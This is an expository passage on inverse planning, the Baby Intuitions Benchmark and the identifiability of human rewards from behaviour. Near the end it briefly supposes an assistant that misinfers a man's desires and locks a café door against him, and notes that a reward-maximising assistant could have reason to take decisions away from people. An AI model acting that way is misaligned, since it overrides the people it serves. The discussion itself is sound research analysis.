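Some invented numbers show why this is a sensible conclusion. Suppose Korean food is worth 6 to him, Mexican food 10 and Lebanese food less than 6, and going to look costs 1 whatever he finds. If he gives the Mexican truck a probability $p$ of being there, the walk is worthwhile when

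$$10p+6(1-p)-1>6,$$

which means $p>0.25$. If Mexican food were worth only 7, he would at best break even, however sure he was of finding it. The detour is therefore evidence about a desire and a belief together.

An observer using a simple cue, such as "people want what they walk towards", could never identify the absent truck as the one the person wanted. An observer could do so with a more elaborate rule, such as "people who look round a corner and turn back wanted something that wasn't there", but that rule would cover only scenes of this type, and other scenes would need other rules.

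Baker and colleagues compared their full model with simpler ones. One assumed that the student knew from the start where the trucks were, so it could explain his detour only as a mistake. Another ignored the effort of walking, so it could not use the extra distance he walked as evidence. They also tested a cue-based model that predicted the ratings from features of his movement. The full model matched people's ratings best, and it matched their ratings of his desires more closely than their ratings of his beliefs. In a second experiment, participants could not see where the food was and had to infer its location from a student's path.

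Jara-Ettinger reports that Bayesian models also produce human-like judgements about goals and helpfulness in simple two-dimensional displays. However, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that some of these studies, including the 2017 one, used fewer than 100 scenes, too few to train a neural network. The food-truck results thus favour inverse planning over simple motion cues, but they do not show how it compares with a trained network.

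### Costs and rewards

The model that ignored walking costs did worse, which fits the naïve utility calculus, the proposal that people understand one another as weighing rewards against costs. On this account, the effort a person accepts or refuses sets limits on how much they want something. Suppose climbing a low wall has a cost of 2 for a child and climbing a high wall has a cost of 5. If she climbs the low wall for a ball but refuses to climb the high one for it, the ball is worth between 2 and 5 to her. If she climbs the high wall for a doll, the doll is worth more than 5. An observer can conclude that she prefers the doll without seeing her choose between the two.

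Infants appear to reason in a similar way. Gandhi and colleagues conclude from a 2017 study of ten-month-olds by Liu and colleagues that infants can infer how much an agent values an object from how far it goes or how hard it tries to get it. According to Jara-Ettinger, older children who assume that people maximise utility can work out others' preferences, knowledge and moral standing. The link with moral standing makes sense because refusing to help when helping would be easy suggests less goodwill than refusing when it would be hard.

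Infants might simply have learned to treat effort as a cue that a person wants something. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary whether the effort was necessary. A detour is reasonable if a wall blocks the direct path and odd if nothing does, even when the movement is identical.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Researchers had been running experiments of this kind with infants since the 1990s. In one described by Gandhi and colleagues, Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed twelve-month-olds a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a big circle. The infants were surprised if the small circle still jumped once the obstacle was gone. In another, Woodward (1998) showed infants of five and nine months a hand repeatedly reaching for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left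 for the bear than when it reached right for the ball.

Gandhi and colleagues turned such studies into a benchmark, a standard set of tests, that both infants and machines can take. The observer watches eight videos of simple coloured shapes moving around a grid, seen from above, in which an agent behaves consistently. A test video then shows an expected or an unexpected ending. The unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier videos but makes less sense given the agent's goal, so an observer who expects the same movements again will tend to be surprised by the ending that fits the goal.

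In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) divided the benchmark into six tasks and showed them to infants about 11 months old. The infants watched at home over Zoom with their caretakers, who kept their own eyes closed. The researchers timed how long each infant looked at each ending, because infants tend to look longer at what surprises them.

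| Task | The first eight videos | Ending that should be more surprising | Did infants look reliably longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | The agent goes to one of two objects, always in about the same place | The objects swap places and the agent goes to the other object | Yes |
| Multi-agent | The agent keeps choosing one object | The same agent, and not a new one, chooses the other object | No |
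| Inaccessible goal | The agent keeps choosing one object | It chooses the other while its favourite is still within reach | No |
| Efficient agent | The agent takes the shortest way round obstacles | It repeats its old path after the obstacles have changed | Yes |
| Inefficient agent | The agent takes the same paths with nothing in the way | It goes on moving inefficiently (earlier studies disagree on whether infants find this surprising) | No |
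| Instrumental action | The agent uses a key to remove a barrier and reach an object | It fetches the key when the barrier no longer blocks the object | No |

These results come from a preregistered experiment with 58 infants, with 47 to 49 usable sessions per task. An earlier experiment with 26 infants included only the goal-directed and efficient-agent tasks and found the same two effects. The replication matters because the goal-directed effect was only just statistically significant both times ($p=0.040$ and $p=0.049$).

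The four negative results do not show that infants lack the abilities in question. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that infants may have taken a new arrangement of obstacles for a new place, where the agent's old goal no longer applied. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appeared only in the expected ending and may have attracted attention because it was new. The key was also unfamiliar, whereas in earlier studies infants understood tools that they already knew or had first tried out.

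### How the neural networks scored

Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks with designs inspired by ToMnet. Two of them, one simple and one recurrent, predicted the agent's next action, and the third predicted the next video frame. They measured surprise as the network's largest prediction error during the test video. A network passed an item if its error was larger for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, so guessing would score 50%.

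The benchmark supplies 28,000 training episodes, each with eight introductory videos and a ninth to predict. The facts a network needs for the goal-directed test appear in separate sets of episodes. In one set, an agent walks to a single object, and in another, an agent consistently chooses the same one of two objects right beside it. To pass the test, the network has to combine these facts and predict that an agent will walk to the object it prefers.

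The networks learned the training tasks but did not combine them. The video network and the recurrent action network tended to predict that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of which it had chosen before. The simple action network scored 26.3% on preferences, well below chance, because it had learned where the agent went rather than which object it went to. All three predicted efficient routes well.

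Later networks improved on parts of this. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) used a video transformer, which learns which earlier parts of a video to use for each prediction. *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) presented IRENE, a network that receives the type, position, colour and shape of each entity in the scene and the spatial relations between entities. The last column of the table gives the scores of a Bayesian inverse planning model.

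| Task (% correct) | Video network | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference (goal-directed) | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient agent, old path repeated | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Inefficient agent | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
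| Instrumental: irrelevant barrier | 77.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

A high score on one row can be misleading. A network that always predicts that the agent will go straight to the object scores well when there is no barrier and badly when there is one. The video network's scores roughly follow this pattern. When Bortoletto and colleagues trained IRENE without examples of keys and barriers, its average on the three instrumental tests rose from 71.5% to 80.4%. They explain that ignoring barriers is an effective shortcut on two of the three tests.

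A version of IRENE trained with only the relations between neighbouring things scored 98.2% on the multi-agent task and 99.7% on the inefficient-agent task, but only 31.7% on the efficient-agent test in the table, which nearly every other model passes. This version is unlikely to have understood agents better than the full one.

Hein and Diepold looked for shortcuts in their own transformer. Its frame predictions usually showed the key disappearing on the first step, before the agent had collected it, because in training the key had always been next to the agent and disappeared early. In the multi-agent task, the transformer sometimes drew the familiar agent in place of the new one. On preferences, it did almost as well with one introductory video as with all eight, and it often relied on the last two frames, when the agent had reached its object. The object an agent ends up beside is a good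 cue to what it wants, but a network can use this cue without modeling how preferences lead to actions.

Newer language models handle much of this material easily when it is presented as text. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) rewrites classic developmental tasks, including Theory of Mind tasks, as multiple-choice questions, and describes most of them as trivial for frontier models. It is therefore meant for small models trained on the kind of language children hear. A model answering a written question does not have to find the agents and objects in a moving picture, and frontier models have learned from large amounts of human writing about what people want. Their success is therefore little evidence of how infants who cannot yet talk infer an agent's goals.

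### How a Bayesian model did better

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes the model in the last column. Like other inverse planners, it infers the agent's goal in each video by assuming Boltzmann-rational choice. It also infers how likely each agent is to choose each object and how efficiently the agent moves (the $\beta$ of the Boltzmann formula). The model is hierarchical because it uses what it infers about these lasting traits to predict the agent's goal and route in the next video.

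A simplified calculation shows how this handles three of the tasks. Suppose the agent can choose a blue or a red object, and the prior on its preference is equivalent to having already seen it choose each once. After it has chosen blue in all eight videos, the probability that it will choose blue next is

$$\frac{8+1}{8+2}=0.9.$$

One of the model's measures of surprise is the total variation distance between its probability distribution over goals at the start of the test and its distribution later. With two objects, this is the absolute change in the probability assigned to either object.

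| Test video | Probability of red beforehand | Surprise once the goal is clear |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent goes to blue | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The same agent goes to red | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A new agent goes to red | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same agent goes to red after a wall has closed off blue | 1 | 0 |

The new agent has no record, so the model uses its prior. In the last row, the model removes the unreachable object from the agent's options and rescales the rest. The model gives each ending that should be surprising a higher score than its paired ending, without needing a separate rule for each task.

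A second measure does the same for efficiency. A pointless detour causes a large revision of $\beta$ if the agent has moved directly eight times, but only a small one if it has always wandered. The third measure rises when an observation is hard to explain under any goal or level of efficiency. The model converts each measure into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three, so one strong surprise is enough to make a video implausible.

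This result is impressive, but the comparison with the networks isn't fair. The benchmark tests whether an observer assumes that agents have stable preferences, move efficiently and cannot reach walled-off objects, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built these assumptions into their model. They also gave it every object's true position and wrote the rules for keys and barriers by hand. They tuned the conversion from surprise to plausibility on artificial data, which Bortoletto and colleagues describe as similar to the test set. For these reasons, Bortoletto and colleagues decline to compare their scores with the model's. IRENE also received a description of the scene instead of raw video, so the model's advantage of not having to interpret video explains only part of the gap.

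Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that their approach takes more design work, which gets harder as environments and goals become more realistic. Its success is good evidence that a few assumptions about agents are enough for these tasks, but weaker evidence that a network couldn't learn those assumptions from better training data.

### The answer key and the infants

The scores measure agreement with the benchmark's answer key, which Gandhi and colleagues based on earlier infant studies. Infants tested on the benchmark itself clearly agreed with that key on only two of six tasks. A model that scores nearly 100% on every task may therefore resemble these infants less than its score suggests.

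The inefficient agent is the clearest example. According to the answer key, an observer should be less surprised when an agent that has always taken detours takes another. The Bayesian model behaves this way 96.6% of the time. The infants' reactions to the two kinds of agent did not differ detectably, and Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect all agents to act efficiently by default. If so, the transformer's score of 34.1% is closer to the infants' behavior than the Bayesian model's score, as Hein and Diepold say. But the evidence for this default expectation is weak, because the infants did not look reliably longer at the inefficient agent's detour.

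Stojnić and colleagues also compared the original three networks with the infants by putting the networks' surprise and the infants' looking time on a common scale. The typical gap between network and infants was 0.297 for the video network, 0.319 for the recurrent action network and 0.492 for the simple one. They calculated that an imaginary observer whose surprise score was always zero would have a gap of 0.143, closer to the infants than any of the networks.

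This result depends as much on the infants as on the networks, because an observer that reacts to nothing will look similar to infants who showed no clear reaction on four tasks. The same problem affects IRENE. Bortoletto and colleagues report that its expectations generally align with the infants' on four tasks, but on three of these the infants' reactions did not differ significantly between the endings.

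Which method comes closest to human inference depends on the people it is compared with. Inverse planning has the best record of matching adults' explicit judgements, and it also scores highest on the principles that researchers attribute to infants. No method has yet been shown to match what infants do across the whole benchmark, and the infant data are probably too noisy to settle the matter. The benchmark also leaves out false beliefs, which were a major focus of the food-truck experiments. A later infant-inspired benchmark by Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024), cited in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), includes belief.

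### Thirty-two million examples

Jara-Ettinger compares how a six-month-old and a network trained on 32 million examples acquire the ability to infer goals. He gets his figure of 175,000 examples a day by dividing the 32 million by about 183 days. For an infant awake ten hours a day, that is about five labelled examples a second. Infants get nothing like this many, so they must learn in some other way or start with more knowledge.

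The figure of 32 million probably refers to the number of examples ToMnet's designers used, which may be more than the network needed. The word "labelled" also makes the task sound harder than it was, because ToMnet mainly learned to predict outcomes that an infant can see by continuing to watch, without being told the goal. A few minutes in a kitchen provide many such examples, though they are far less varied than millions of different mazes.

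A larger problem is that the network started with random weights, whereas a newborn's brain is already shaped by evolution. Stojnić and colleagues write that infants' foundational knowledge "reflects our evolutionary inheritance". Comparing the network's whole training with six months of an infant's life leaves out that inheritance.

Whether to count evolution depends on the purpose of the comparison. If we want to know how much it takes to produce an observer that can infer goals from nothing, we should count it, but the infant's total is then unknown because natural selection doesn't supply training examples that anyone could count. To compare how much a prepared observer needs to see of a new actor, we should leave out both evolution and the network's training. The gap nearly disappears on that measure, since the infants watched eight videos and a trained ToMnet could predict an actor's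 choices after a single episode, at least in mazes like those it had trained on.

An engineer who trains a network from scratch still has to supply the 32 million examples, whatever evolution provided to humans. Gandhi and colleagues similarly compare the eight videos shown to infants with the thousands used to train their networks. They meant the training set to be a generous substitute for the introduction that infants get in the laboratory, and point out that nobody has tested whether infants would also benefit from that training set.

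Counting evolution as part of human learning weakens the objection that networks learn slowly. But it may strengthen the case for IRL as an account of how people infer goals. If infants are born expecting agents to act efficiently, they start with much the same assumption that an IRL designer writes in by hand.

Psychologists disagree about what underlies infants' understanding of other people's actions. Stojnić and colleagues describe one account in which infants have a unified set of abstract concepts, such as efficiency and goal-directedness, and another in which they intuitively understand mental states. In a third, infants' knowledge grows out of their own experience of acting. ToMnet had no such experience in training, because it was trained only on observations of other agents.

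### What agreement shows about mechanism

When a model's judgements match people's, the model has captured what people conclude from the evidence, but people might reach those conclusions by a different process. ToMnet learned to approximate Bayes' rule without being given the formula. People might similarly have learned a fast mapping from behaviour to desires that gives nearly the same answers as inverse planning in familiar scenes.

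Jara-Ettinger suggests that people may use both kinds of method. He proposes a hybrid of a fast network and a full model of choice, and compares it to a division in human thought between fast, automatic detection of agents and slower, richer reasoning about their minds. If so, a close fit to considered ratings, like those in the food-truck experiments, would be evidence mainly about the slower part.

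Comparing a model with deliberately weakened versions of it is more informative than a close fit alone. The food-truck model matched people's judgements less well when it left out false beliefs or the effort of walking, so those judgements must be sensitive to both, whatever process produces them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues planned a similar test of each measure of surprise on its own, and expected none to be enough. A measure of goal change is uninformative when there is only one object, and a measure of efficiency change cannot detect when an efficient agent switches to a new object.

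Researchers can also examine a network's processing directly. Hein and Diepold compared their transformer's internal activity after it was shown an efficient agent with its activity after an inefficient one. The lowest layers responded differently to the two agents, but the difference almost vanished in the higher layers, which explains why the network's later predictions were nearly the same for both. Those predictions resembled those of an observer who expects everyone to be efficient, even though the network's lowest layers had distinguished the agents.

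## Whether desires can be recovered from behaviour at all

An observer can agree with everyone else about what an actor wants and still be wrong, because the others have seen only behaviour too. Ng and Russell raised this problem when they posed IRL, noting in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. One of these is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), no single experiment can rule out the zero reward function.

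Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change what a rational actor should do. A more troublesome kind comes from adding a "potential" $\Phi$, which assigns an arbitrary number to each state:

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. The differences between actions stay the same, and so does the behaviour.

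Suppose an actor gets a reward of 10 for entering a café, which ends the episode, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. Let $\Phi$ be 9 two steps from the café, 10 one step away, and 0 inside.

| Action | Original reward | Reward with the potential added |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps away: move closer | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps away: stand still | 0 | −0.9 |
| One step away: enter the café | 10 | 0 |
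| One step away: stand still | 0 | −1 |
| One step away: move back | 0 | −1.9 |

One actor enjoys a café, while another gets nothing from it but dislikes standing still or moving away from its original address. They behave identically until the café moves across the road. Then the first actor goes to the new address and the second keeps walking to the old one.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result for actors who choose by the "soft" values of maximum causal entropy. Even if the observer knows how the world works and how much the actor discounts the future, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping. More recordings of the same kind do not remove this ambiguity. In a numerical example in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), the observer knew the complete optimal policy and still arrived at the wrong reward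 function.

Watching the actor in different surroundings does help, as the café's move shows. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if actions have sufficiently different effects across the environments observed, the inferred reward will transfer to new ones, even if the observer has not fully identified it. The observer can also assume more about the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors on the reward's sparsity and rank. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, so assuming sparsity favours the explanation that the actor likes the café over the explanation that the actor has many small dislikes.

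### The planner and the reward

These remedies rely on knowing how the actor turns desires into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that knowledge. They describe an actor by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the actor's rationality, biases and bad habits. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

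"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) assumes an observer that already knows an agent's whole policy and how the world works. The observer can therefore predict every action, and only has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner, which maps reward functions to policies. The paper's first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$. To prove this, let $p$ return $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. So without assumptions about the planner, even complete knowledge of behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

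Consider an actor who always walks to the café.

| Explanation | Reward for the café | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| He likes it and chooses well | +1 | Maximises reward |
| He dislikes it and always chooses the worst option | −1 | Minimises reward |
| He would go there whatever he wanted | Any number | Ignores reward |

The second explanation works because minimising a negated reward is the same as maximising the original. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)$. This is true in every environment, so the first two explanations always make the same predictions. If the café moves and he follows it, he is clearly not walking to the old address out of habit, which counts against the third explanation. But we can then define another planner that ignores rewards and walks to wherever the café is.

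### Why simplicity does not settle it

The second and third explanations seem absurd, and a natural way to justify that judgment is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it.

In any explanation that fits, running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a short program can turn the policy into an absurd explanation of close to minimum complexity, for instance by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input and setting all rewards to zero. The reward-minimising explanation is about as simple as the true one, since it only adds two minus signs. Both results assume a programming language in which operations like negation are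 short to write.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, in which case Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. One of their reasons is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true description of the planner would have to include such details.

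If the conjecture is false, the true explanation might be as simple as the absurd ones, but the observer would be only slightly better off, because simplicity still would not pick it out. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either.

### How badly an assistant could do

Suppose an assistant has to act on someone's behalf without knowing their reward function. Its regret is the value it loses by following policy $\pi$ instead of the best policy for the true reward:

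$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)=V_R^*(s)-V_R^{\pi}(s).$$

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)\;\ge\;\frac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)(s).$$

Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some possible reward function will be at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

For example, an assistant must either open the café door or lock it, and each outcome is worth between −1 and 1 to the person. Either choice risks a regret of 2, the largest possible, because the chosen outcome could be worth −1 and the other 1. Tossing a coin halves the worst expected regret to 1, and no strategy reduces it further.

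This is a worst-case bound. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner cannot rule out a loss of half the available reward, but the bound doesn't mean that an assistant will probably do this badly or lose that much on average.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People often agree when they judge one another's desires and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is strong enough to rule out an actor who always does the worst thing. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is too strong because it treats systematic biases as noise, and they hope weaker assumptions will be enough.

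Another possible way to infer an actor's desires is to examine its internal workings. In one example, a poker player, Alice, holds a full house and would lose only if Bob had four tens. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calls when it estimates a good chance of winning or a poor one. This only works if we know what the program's variables represent, and working out the equivalent for a human brain is a hard problem in itself.

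### Learning the actor's biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well desires can be inferred from behaviour under weaker assumptions. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer that wrongly attributed this to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing at night, and delete her draft so that she could do it again.

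They used a neural network as the planner. It received a map and a reward function and produced a policy. They assumed that an actor plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions:

- The observer knows the actor's rewards in some tasks. It trains the planner on these tasks, then keeps the planner fixed and adjusts the rewards in the other tasks until the planner reproduces the behaviour.
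- The actor is close to optimal. The observer first trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal actors, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

The simulated actors moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. The twelve types of actor included short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, and half of the types had added Boltzmann noise. The score is the true reward earned by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

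| How the observer got its planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal actor | 67.0% |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann actor | 79.7% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Network that started near-optimal, then learned with the rewards | 86.4% |
| Network that learned with the rewards from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. When the network did not start near rationality, it found combinations of planner and reward that fitted the behaviour, but the rewards were useless.

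Shah and colleagues were cautious about the two successful methods because a neural network plans only approximately. When the actor was optimal, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. They concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their full results favour learning somewhat more, since the exact planner did very badly with some of the noisy actors and averaged only 71.9% over all twelve types of actor. No real people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether human biases are regular enough to learn in this way.

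### Learning what the actor wrongly believes

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) considered errors caused by mistaken beliefs about what actions do. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road may have steered sensibly for a dry one. They observe the actor in tasks with known rewards, find the beliefs under which its actions would have been nearly optimal, and use those beliefs to infer what the actor wants in new tasks.

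One known task is not enough to identify an actor's beliefs, because an observer who has only seen the actor head for a single target can explain every action by supposing the actor believes it leads straight there. Watching the actor do several tasks with different targets rules this explanation out. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the actor's beliefs are not too far from the truth.

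In a simulated grid world, ordinary IRL failed to learn the rewards of an actor with mistaken beliefs, but succeeded when given the beliefs the new method had learned. Learning beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect this with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

In another experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The method inferred that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. A program then used this inference to work out where each player meant to go next and fired the thrusters that would take the craft there. With this help, players made significantly more successful landings. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the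 game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is the best evidence here that inferring a mistaken belief can help a real person. It is weaker evidence that the players held the inferred belief, because the help also made the craft move 30% more slowly on average, which might have made the game easier whatever they believed.

### Actors who plan only a few steps ahead

An actor with correct beliefs can still fail because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an actor who searches for a plan until a limited budget runs out, carries out the best partial plan found, and then plans again. The budget is random, and so is the search, which usually explores the most promising option next. The observer keeps a set of guesses about the actor's goal and current plan, and extends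 a plan only when the actor has reached the end of it. This spares the observer from solving the whole problem for every goal in advance, which standard IRL requires.

In one maze, an actor needs keys to reach one of three gems. It uses its only key on the first door to the blue gem, without noticing that it needed to collect two more keys first. The actor can no longer get the blue gem, but the model correctly infers that the actor wanted it.

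In another maze, the actor passes a key it will need and has to go back for it. People quickly conclude that it wants the blue gem. A Bayesian IRL model with Boltzmann noise keeps rating the yellow one more likely, because it assigns a fairly high probability to turning back by mistake. Over ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed, the limited-planning model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. This pilot study had only eight participants.

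Another test used actors that did not plan as the model assumed. The figures show how often the model ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of the trajectory.

| Actor | Maze with gems (3 goals) | Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) |
|---|---|---|
| Plans as the model assumes | 73% | 87% |
| Gives up planning much sooner | 53% | 70% |
| Optimal | 80% | 80% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |

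The model works well on real people, given how simple its account of planning is. But choosing among three or five known goals is much easier than recovering a reward function. The model also assumes that the actor is trying to reach its goal, so it rules out the reward minimiser without evidence.

### When the model of the actor is slightly wrong

No designer will model the actor's planner exactly, so it matters how much errors in that model distort the inferred desires. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far an actor's behaviour can depart from each standard assumption before inference fails. They are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), where they conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

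An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can misjudge what someone wants. Suppose Harold buys a sandwich at a nearby cart instead of walking ten steps further to a restaurant. If his discount factor is 0.8, this only shows that he values the sandwich at more than $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of the restaurant meal. An observer who thinks his discount factor is 0.9 will conclude that he values it at more than $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. The ratio between the two figures grows with every extra step. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the standard models are not robust to a wrong discount factor, or to a wrong account of what actions do. Part of the reason is that two reward functions that differ by a potential lead to the same behaviour under one discount factor but can lead to different behaviour under another.

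Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too prove that a tiny error in the model can ruin the inference when actions are continuous, as in steering. But the example in their proof is contrived, because it changes the actor's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happened to record. They then assume that the actor's choices respond smoothly to what it wants, so that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better never makes them switch. Under a precise version of this assumption, with a constant $c$,

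$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The left side of the inequality is the average squared error in the reward's parameters $\theta$, and the right side is the average distance between the actor's true policy $\pi^*$ and the observer's model of it, $\tilde\pi$. Halving that distance halves the bound on the reward error.

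Hong and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander with ten people. They trained a network to imitate the players, then gave the observer a series of models ranging from near-optimal play to the imitation. As the model came closer to human play, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. But the observer had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. The researchers also knew which way to adjust the model, which someone studying a new bias would not. Their theory assumes that the true reward is identifiable, so it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically bad answer without knowing it.

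A known bias can make rewards easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational actor keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't show which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which lets an observer identify it.

Researchers have also tried asking people for better evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that people demonstrating a task pay attention to only some of what they care about. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup might think about spills and forget the laptop on the table. The robot asks for further demonstrations that focus on the neglected features. Its model has a separate rationality parameter for each feature, assumed to be high for the features it asked about, and keeps the underlying reward fixed. This avoids treating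 forgetfulness as indifference, provided that people do attend to what the robot asks about.

### Who needs the true reward

The theorem does not limit how well an observer can predict behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's observer predicts it perfectly from the start. Shah and colleagues tested prediction in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls. Their results for an optimal actor show how much an observer's success at predicting behaviour can differ from its success at recovering desires.

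| Observer's planner | Score for inferred reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning algorithm | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network that started near-optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network that learned from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Predicting actions with high accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good. Even so, the observer that was worst at inferring what the actor wanted was the best at predicting what it would do. A car that only has to predict whether a pedestrian will cross could use that observer.

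An assistant can predict a person's behaviour correctly and still fail to help them. If it concluded that a man walking to a café hates coffee and is bad at avoiding it, it would predict his walk correctly, but it would then lock the door to stop him. Even an assistant that knows his true reward may go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if he is not fully rational, an assistant that maximises his reward has a reason to take decisions away from him.

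Cuzzolin and colleagues cited the theorem to argue against learning purely from behaviour, and it supports them on one point. ToMnet's designers could tell that its embeddings grouped actors by favourite object because they had written the actors' reward functions themselves. If the actors' rationality were unknown, a group that always went to the orange object might like orange, or might dislike it and choose badly, and training on more behaviour would not show which.

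ToMnet's predictions may still be accurate despite the theorem, which applies just as much to systems with explicit desires. IRL avoids this limit only by assuming a planner. Adding modules for desires and emotions, as Cuzzolin and Morelli propose, would not avoid it if the system were rewarded only for predicting behaviour. Such a system needs assumptions about the planner or other evidence, such as people's own reports or their emotional expressions.

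### Inferring values from other values

Even an observer that interprets every action correctly will learn only about the desires people have had a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Most people have never done anything that shows this desire, but we can be confident that even strangers have it, because a scorpion threatens other things they value, such as their health. He argues that statistics about other people cannot fill all such gaps, since some outcomes, like a new kind of catastrophe, have no precedent.

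His solution is to apply inverse planning to values as well as actions. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu. Conversely, if we know that she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine helps, we can predict before she acts that she will value the vaccine.

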